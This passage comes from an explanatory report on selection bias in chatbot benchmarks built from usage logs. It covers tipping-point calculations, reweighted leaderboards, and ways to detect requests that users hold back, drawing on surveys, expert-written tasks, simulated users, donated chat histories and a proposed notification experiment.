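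If people ask for only a quarter of the long texts they need, λ is 1.27. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the average score on logged long texts would be 0.127 too high. If they ask for almost every short text they need, λ and the bias are both close to zero for short texts.

The analyst first uses all the needs, whether or not they led to a request, to estimate γ and calculate λ for each request. The analyst then regresses the scores on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and β gives scores corrected for selection.

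The first step requires a list of unasked requests and their characteristics, which a chat log does not contain. The method also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution unless z includes a variable that affects whether people ask but has no direct effect on the score. A randomly displayed notice that the chatbot can write long texts might qualify, but only if it does not also change how people word their requests.

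### The same problem in lending

Lenders have tried for decades to estimate how the applicants they turned down would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. They have a completed form from each rejected applicant, whereas a benchmark maker has no record of a request that a user held back. Even so, the results have been disappointing. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews studies of augmentation, which gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, and reports that none found a significant improvement. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), reject inference depends entirely on expert judgement when data are missing not at random, so nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

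Bücker's study shows how hard it is to find data that would help. He returned to a 2013 analysis he had co-written of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those ended in default. The analysis relied on a shadow variable, which has to predict repayment but have no separate influence on acceptance. This is the reverse of the extra variable in Heckman's method.

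The 2013 analysis used the number of months at the current address because it had almost no effect on acceptance. But it also had almost no connection with default, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. Of the 13 characteristics the bank used, only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but it also had one of the strongest effects on acceptance. Bücker also found no suitable variable in 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club.

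He argues that we should expect this, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them. Chatbot users may create the same problem. If they decide what to ask by guessing how well the chatbot will do, anything that predicts a good answer is also likely to affect whether they ask.

### Bounds and a tipping point

An analyst who doesn't know s(x) can still calculate how much the missing requests could matter. The widest bounds assume nothing about them. In the two-model example, 26 of every 100 needs never reach the benchmark, and model A averages 0.884 on the other 74. Its average over all needs therefore lies between 0.74 × 0.884 = 0.654, if it failed on all the missing needs, and 0.914, if it handled them all perfectly. For model B, the range is 0.648 to 0.908. These bounds are too wide to rank the models, and calculating them requires the total number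 of needs, which a log does not contain.

A tipping-point calculation asks a narrower question, namely how common long texts would have to be to change the ranking. Let a be model A's lead on short texts and b be model B's lead on long ones. The models tie when long texts make up a share

π* = a/(a + b) = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.40) = 4.8%

of needs. The table shows the corrected scores for different values of this share. The second column gives the chance that a need for a long text reaches the benchmark, relative to a short one, that would explain a log with 2.7% long texts.

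| Long texts as a share of needs | Relative chance of inclusion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.780 | 0.844 |

Model B is better if more than 4.8% of needs are for long texts. For that to be true, people would have to hold back more than about 44% of their requests for long texts, assuming they hold back none for short ones and the later steps treat both types alike. The analyst only has to judge whether it is plausible that people hold back that much, which doesn't require an exact value for s(x).

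The answer depends on how many of the logged prompts ask for long texts. If only 1% did, roughly the share that explicitly ask for them in WildChat, people would have to hold back about 80% of such requests before model B became the better choice. That assumption is much stronger, but not absurd for a chatbot that never writes more than 2,000 words.

The tipping point is an estimate because it depends on model A's measured lead of 0.02 on short texts, which comes from 973 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.014. If the true lead were 0.04, the tipping point would be 9.1%. If A had no lead on short texts, B would be better overall whenever anyone needed a long text.

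With more than two request types, there is no single tipping point, but an analyst can define a range of plausible mixes and check its corners. A weighted average changes linearly with its weights, so a model that leads at every corner leads everywhere in the range. If long texts make up between 5% and 20% of needs, model B leads at both ends and therefore throughout. If the range starts at 3% instead, A leads at 3% and B at 20%. Hait shows that testing several corners needs no extra statistical correction, because the model must pass the test at every corner.

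### Recomputing a leaderboard for another mix

Some methods produce a new ranking for any mix of prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to rank models for uses that are rare in Chatbot Arena. Only 0.6% of its prompts involve SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable ranking requires 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, so the researchers would have needed roughly a million votes in total.

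They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how people would vote on a given prompt. For each prompt z, it produces a score θ(z) for every one of 130 chatbots. The predicted chance that people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z))))

To rank the chatbots for a company's own requests, the researchers would take these steps:

1. Collect a sample of the company's prompts.
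2. Predict the chance of each chatbot beating each other one on every prompt.
3. Average these chances over the sample.
4. Find the single set of scores that best fits the averages.

For example, if B has a 45% chance of winning on short texts and an 80% chance on long ones, its overall chance is 48.5% when a tenth of the prompts ask for long texts and 52% when a fifth do.

For mathematics and for prompts in Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce rankings close to those calculated from actual votes. Both are large categories in the Arena data, so this is a fairly easy test. For a type with few votes, the method relies on similar prompts of other types, so its accuracy depends on how similar those prompts are. Frick and colleagues also used the method to choose a chatbot for each question in LiveBench, a benchmark with objective answers, and got better results than with any single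 chatbot. This suggests that the predictions also work for some new prompts, but it does not test a ranking for requests that Arena users hold back.

The method also needs examples of the requests in the target mix. A company can supply its own chat history, but that history omits whatever its employees have learned not to ask. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a related method for coding benchmarks. It estimates how common each existing prompt would be in a new set and weights the old results accordingly, so here too somebody has to write or collect the new set first.

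### How far rankings move

Reweighting changes some rankings a lot and others not at all. Hait compared 15 models on MMLU with equal weight for every subject, with weights proportional to the number of questions, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order under all three weightings. The top model beat the second in every one of the 57 subjects, so no set of subject weights could have reversed those two. He cautions that his three mixes were similar, which makes the result weak evidence about larger shifts.

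*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts in each of four benchmarks. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places about half the time, but on a test of summarising news articles, models changed places in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

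Giving each prompt an independent random weight, known as the Bayesian bootstrap, is a standard way to measure sampling error. The ANLI result therefore mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. It is weak evidence of what would happen if one type of request became more common. In a separate test, Ailem and colleagues weighted prompts according to which models got them right and found shifts of up to five places in the rankings.

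*BenchScope* (2026) varied the weights of six whole benchmarks in a combined leaderboard. The top model changed in 12% of random draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they were very uneven. Removing MMLU-Pro alone moved the leader down to fourth. But the leaderboard covers well over a thousand models, so the top models probably have close scores.

When two models are nearly tied, a very small change in the data can reverse their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that had been second lost to a much weaker model. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, not an estimate of how a realistic change in the mix of prompts would affect the ranking.

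The most relevant evidence for log-based benchmarks compares model rankings across actual request types. Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena comparisons from 2025 into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. Some of this variation is noise, since small categories have few votes, but MiniMax-M1's record of 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics is hard to explain by chance.

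*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also found large differences between languages, tasks and periods in about 89,000 Arena votes. The overall ranking could predict the winner with at least 70% confidence for only 10.3% of votes. Models of similar quality would also produce close votes, so a different mix of prompts wouldn't necessarily change the ranking for the other 89.7%.

These results are consistent with the tipping-point formula. Weights can change which model ranks higher when two models are close overall and have different strengths. When one model is better at everything, the mix affects only the size of its lead.

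### Whose needs count

Even if we knew everything people need, we would still have to decide how much each need counts. Jung and colleagues call the choice of prompts for a leaderboard "inherently a value-laden process". Suppose long texts make up 4% of needs. If every need counts equally, model A scores slightly higher, 0.876 to 0.873. If the benchmark instead counts time saved, and a long text saves as much time as five short ones, long texts make up 17% of the total and model B scores higher, 0.849 to 0.797.

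Counting people instead of requests can make an even larger difference, as it did to the share of fiction that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat. It gives a daily user the same weight as a one-time visitor, whereas counting requests gives the most weight to the people who use the chatbot most. A company choosing a model for its existing customers might prefer to count requests, while a public body choosing one for everyone might prefer to count people. Benchmark designers face a similar choice about whether an urgent medical question should count more than a joke.

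One solution is to let readers set the weights, as on a leaderboard built by Jung and colleagues, where users choose categories and decide how much each counts. In their hypothetical example, a team building a tutoring service leaves out software development and gives more weight to explanations suited to teenagers. This works for people who know what they need, but it also lets a company choose the weights that put its own model first. That would be easier to detect if benchmark developers published a separate score for every request type and fixed the weights for the headline score before testing any models.

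## Finding requests that the logs do not contain

Reweighting a log cannot add request types that never appear in it, and choosing the weights requires outside information about what people need. Researchers can look for that information when a product improves, ask people directly, or have experts write tasks from their own work. They can also simulate users or follow real ones over several years.

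### When a product improves

The launch of a new ability offers a natural experiment. The analyst picks a type of request that the ability serves and compares its share of all requests over some months before the launch with its share after the excitement has passed. A lasting rise suggests that people had been holding these requests back.

ChatGPT's image generation improved in spring 2025. In OpenAI's usage study, multimedia requests grew from 2% of messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later. The share spiked in April 2025, then fell but stayed well above its old level.

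The most generous interpretation is that the whole lasting rise was demand that already existed. In July 2024, every 100 messages included 2 multimedia requests and 98 others. If the 98 others stayed the same, multimedia would need 7.4 requests to reach a 7% share. On this interpretation, people in July 2024 were making only about 27% of the multimedia requests they would have made with the better generator.

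That figure is probably too low. The baseline comes from nine months before the spike, so some of the growth may have had other causes. According to the documentation for Signals, OpenAI's public usage data, the multimedia category includes not only creating images but also analysing them, as when a student photographs a homework problem, and retrieving other media.

Novelty and publicity also inflate the rise. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in roughly the first week, or about five each. Portraits in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli went viral, and at the peak ChatGPT gained a million new users an hour. Many people try a new feature once out of curiosity. Others copy an idea they have just seen, so someone who wanted a Ghibli-style family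 portrait in April may not have been holding that request back in February. New users also raise the share if they come mainly to make images.

Waiting for the spike to pass removes much of the novelty, but a wait of months also gives people time to develop new needs. OpenAI's usage study found that messages per active user grew over time regardless of when people joined, and attributed this partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering what existing models could do. Some held-back requests may therefore take months to appear.

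ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, is a similar case with a much smaller apparent effect. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after the launch, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The worldwide share was less than one percentage point above its mid-2025 level, and it had been rising throughout 2026. People who wanted pictures may already have been asking for them, so a better generator would have drawn out few requests that users had been holding back.

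Reports from the weeks after the launch show why it matters who makes the requests. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India* describes limited overall growth with sharp spikes in a few emerging markets. LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%* cites OpenAI as saying that image use rose by more than 50% and that nearly 60% of daily users were "new log-ins". If these were all newcomers who each made as many images as everyone else, returning users would account for only 0.6 times the old total (40% of 1.5), and newcomers would explain the entire increase. The phrase "new log-ins" is too vague to settle whether this happened.

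Anyone can repeat the comparison for other launches, because OpenAI publishes monthly topic shares from July 2024 to September 2026. But these shares cover the whole service, so they cannot show whether a change comes from existing users asking for more or from new users wanting something different. Distinguishing the two requires individual records, as in the test proposed earlier for long texts.

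The same method would work for a relaxed refusal policy. An analyst would count requests of the newly permitted kind before the change and some months after it, ideally with a comparison group still under the old rules. Publicity could distort these counts even more than it distorts counts around a launch, since some people would send borderline requests only to test the new limit.

### Asking workers what they want

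Surveys can cover needs that no product yet meets. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, describe WORKBank, a database of answers from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations in the United States. They collected it as follows:

1. They took descriptions of computer-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.
2. Workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then confirmed which of their occupation's tasks they knew.
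3. For each task, workers considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job to AI.
4. They rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).
5. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do each task.

The fourth step's wording is well suited to measuring latent demand because workers are told to assume that the system can do the task. Workers' wishes also correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings of current ability (rank correlation 0.17), so participants were not simply listing things they had seen AI do well.

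The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Shao and colleagues then compared the ratings with use of Anthropic's Claude.ai chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of that use. The researchers interpret this as a sign that latent needs are missing from usage logs.

They may be right, but the comparison should account for how many people work in those ten occupations. If the occupations employ 1% of the people who could use a chatbot at work, their share of use is about what one would expect. Workers in them may also prefer another chatbot, or have an employer who forbids Claude.

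Ratings also measure how strongly people want something, not how often they would ask for it. For example, an office manager might rate writing the annual report 5 and sorting the day's messages 3, but ask for the first once a year and the second about 250 times. A benchmark maker who used the ratings as the target mix, p(x), would give the report far too much weight.

People who say in a survey that they want AI help with a task may never request it. Answering the survey takes almost no effort, whereas using a chatbot means explaining the task, supplying the files and checking the result. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that, in every major occupational group, AI could save time on a larger share of tasks than people used Claude for. Some of that gap may be requests people hold back, but some of it is work they would rather do themselves.

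Asking workers about complete automation can also miss requests they would make. In arts, design and media, workers were favourable to automating only 17.1% of tasks. One participant wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation". Someone who would never hand over a whole illustration might still ask for ten titles for it. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership between person and machine.

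Shao and colleagues caution that some workers may know little about what AI can do, or may hide their views for fear of losing their jobs. A follow-up study could give the same workers a capable model for a few months and compare what they asked for with what they had said they wanted.

### Tasks written by experts

A benchmark maker can also bypass users' choices by starting from the work itself. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did this at OpenAI:

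1. They selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks were at least 60% digital. This produced 44 occupations.
3. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, who turned their own work into test items. Each item has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product.
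4. Other experts reviewed every item at least three times.
5. For 220 items that are now public, experts compared unlabelled work by models and people and chose the better.

GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. Some involve design files, videos or slide decks, and one comes with 38 reference files. WildChat's text-only service could not have recorded such tasks in their original form, so their probability of inclusion was zero. GDPval can include them if an expert does that kind of work, even if no one has ever taken them to a chatbot.

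Expert selection has its own biases. Every occupation contributes 30 tasks, or 2.3% of the total, however many people do the job. The rules exclude physical work and tasks that depend on personal information, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues. The tasks take seven hours on average, which suggests that five-minute chores are rare, although people may need help with those far more often.

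GDPval contains no tasks from private life. OpenAI's usage study found that by June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with paid work. GDPval's approach therefore suits a benchmark of professional capability much better than one of everything people want from a chatbot.

The requests are also unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real workers often have to figure out what the task is, and found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. A good score on an expert's finished brief may overstate how well the model would do if an ordinary user described the same need.

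The public set has only five tasks for each occupation. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that covering an occupation would require sampling more tasks. If a model succeeds on three of five randomly chosen tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

Newer collections cover a wider range of work. GDPWorks, described in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. Its median task takes an expert 4 hours and comes with six files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file in GDPval's public set. *DAYJOB* (2026) focuses on long tasks in healthcare and finance, such as writing an appeal letter to an insurer or preparing audit papers from a mixed set of records. Such records are often confidential, so chat logs are especially likely to under-sample this work.

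Expert-written tasks can supply prompts of a type missing from the logs, but the proportion of each type has to come from another source. Covering more occupations does not make a collection of these tasks a sample of demand. GDPWorks is explicitly not weighted by GDP, and even correct GDP weights would measure the value of the work rather than how often people want help with it.

### Simulated users

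Simulation can produce conversations that no real user has had. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired 806 tasks in six fields, from health to travel, with different simulated users and tested 20 models. A language model plays each user from a card that describes the person's knowledge, preferences and manner. The chatbot being tested does not see the card and has to respond to what the simulated user types.

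In five of the six fields, every version of a conversation starts with the same question and first reply, then continues according to the card, so the task stays fixed while the user varies. On 132 customer service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting users and 72.0% of those with users who asked for reasons.

Astra's average success rate depends on how common each kind of user is. It would be 92.4% if one user in ten asked for reasons and the rest were self-doubting, and 83.3% if the two kinds were equally common. PersonaChatBench does not show which figure is closer to real use, because Deng and colleagues chose the personas for contrast and have not measured how common they are in any real population.

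The health tasks show a related problem for logs. All 20 models gathered more of the relevant medical history from an informed, forthcoming patient than from a reserved novice in a hurry, by an average of 7.1 points out of 100. If patients like the novice seldom use chatbots, a log could have the right mix of illnesses and still overstate how well the model serves patients overall.

Simulated users are less suited to measuring reluctance. The researchers give them a task and have them start talking, so none holds back a request because asking seems pointless. They can leave early, but when they leave depends heavily on their instructions. In the finance tasks, simulated users stopped after the first reply in 60% of conversations when they had no persona and in 7% when they had one. In the five fields where Deng and colleagues checked whether simulated users followed their cards, an average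 of 95.7% of conversations passed, but this does not show that the users behaved as real people would.

### Donated histories

People's own chat histories contain real behaviour over a much longer period. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their personal data from OpenAI and donate it. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people the right to request this data. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

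Unlike WildChat's users, most donors typed these messages without expecting researchers to read them. The histories also cover longer periods, 714 days on average, so researchers can look for requests that stop and later return. If someone failed to get a usable picture in 2023, asked for none in 2024 and then asked for one every week after the generator improved, the history would be good evidence that they had been holding back requests. Researchers could interview the person to find out whether they had needed pictures in between.

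Karnam and colleagues did not run that test, but they did find that people's requests became more varied. They had GPT-4o label the topic of each conversation and calculated the Shannon diversity of each donor's topics:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the person's conversations on topic j. The value is 0 if every conversation has the same topic and rises as conversations spread over more topics. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as here, that is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5.

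This could mean that a better model brought out requests people had held back, but diversity also rises when people use the chatbot more. Three conversations in a month can cover at most three topics, so H cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10. With six conversations, the limit is ln 6, or 1.79. Someone with a wide range of needs could therefore go from about 1.0 to 1.7 just by having twice as many conversations. Karnam and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. Drawing the same number of conversations from each person in each month would remove the effect.

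The topic labels add some uncertainty, since GPT-4o's label matched the human-checked topic in 70% of 50 sampled conversations. A more serious limit is that donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes people who tried ChatGPT, were disappointed and left. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have qualified. Donated histories can thus show how requests change only among committed users.

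### Telling users that a limit has gone

None of these sources isolates the effect of what people believe a chatbot can do. A company could isolate it by giving everyone the same model and telling only some people what it can do. The experiment below uses requests for long texts as an example, on a service whose old model wrote at most 2,000 words and whose new model can write 10,000.

The company would first draw prompts separately from three groups of consenting users:

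- new users, in their first week;
- long-standing users, who joined at least six months ago and are still active;
- departed users, who have not returned for three months.

A random sample of all prompts would consist mostly of requests from frequent users. Sampling new, long-standing and departed users separately makes it possible to compare what each group asks for and how well a model handles it. If new users request long texts much more often than long-standing users do, the long-standing users may have learned not to ask, although the two groups may also have different jobs. Departed users' prompts are also hard to interpret, because people leave for reasons other than bad replies, such as price.

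Random assignment deals with the differences between people:

1. Several weeks before the experiment, ask all participants what kinds of documents they have recently needed, how long these were and how they produced them. Include many kinds, so that the questions do not draw attention to long texts.
2. Give everyone the new model.
3. Tell a random half of each group that the chatbot can now write up to 10,000 words in one reply. Send the other half an equally prominent notice about an unrelated feature. Departed users would get theirs by email.
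4. Ignore the first two weeks, when people may be trying the feature out, and follow everyone for another ten.
5. Count the people who ask for at least one long text, and the number of separate documents they ask for, so that retries do not count as new needs.
6. At the end, ask people in both halves whether they knew about the new limit and believed it.

The unrelated notice matters most for departed users, because any email might bring some of them back. Since both halves get an email, a difference in their later requests comes from the news about long texts and not from the reminder that the service exists.

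Suppose 3% of the people who received the news ask for a long text, compared with 2% of the others. This would mean that a third of the people who would ask if they knew were holding back because they did not know. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3,800 people in each half. If the news raised the figure only to 2.5%, each half would need about 13,800. A large chatbot company could easily recruit that many active users, but perhaps not that many former users.

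A rise alone would not prove that the demand existed before, because people might get the idea of writing a novel from the notice. Held-back demand would be the better explanation if the rise lasted the full ten weeks and occurred mainly among people who had earlier reported needing long documents. The earlier check for a matching fall in "continue" messages and section-by-section requests also applies here.

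The evidence would count against held-back demand if the two halves made equally many requests, even though most people told about the change remembered and believed it and many had needed long documents. A rise that faded within two weeks, or was just as large among people with no earlier need, would also count against it. If few people believed the notice, or most of the other half had heard the news elsewhere, finding no difference would be weak evidence either way.

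The result would apply only to users who consented and to the limit named in the notice. People may hold back other requests because of limits the company has not thought to ask about.

| Source | What it can add to a log | Whether it shows how common a need is | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch | Requests people make once an ability improves | Partly, among users of that service | Novelty, publicity and newcomers inflate the rise |
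| Worker survey | Tasks people want done, whether or not they have asked | Only with separate data on how often each task arises | Wishes may not become requests |
| Expert-written tasks | Work nobody has taken to a chatbot | No | Favours well-specified digital work in occupations with high total pay |
| Simulated users | Different ways of pursuing the same task | No | Researchers choose the personas and a model plays them |
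| Donated histories | The same person's requests before and after a change | Only among donors | Leaves out light users and people who left early |
| Notification experiment | Requests held back because of a belief about one limit | Yes, for that limit and among participants | The notice may create new needs, and the news may spread |
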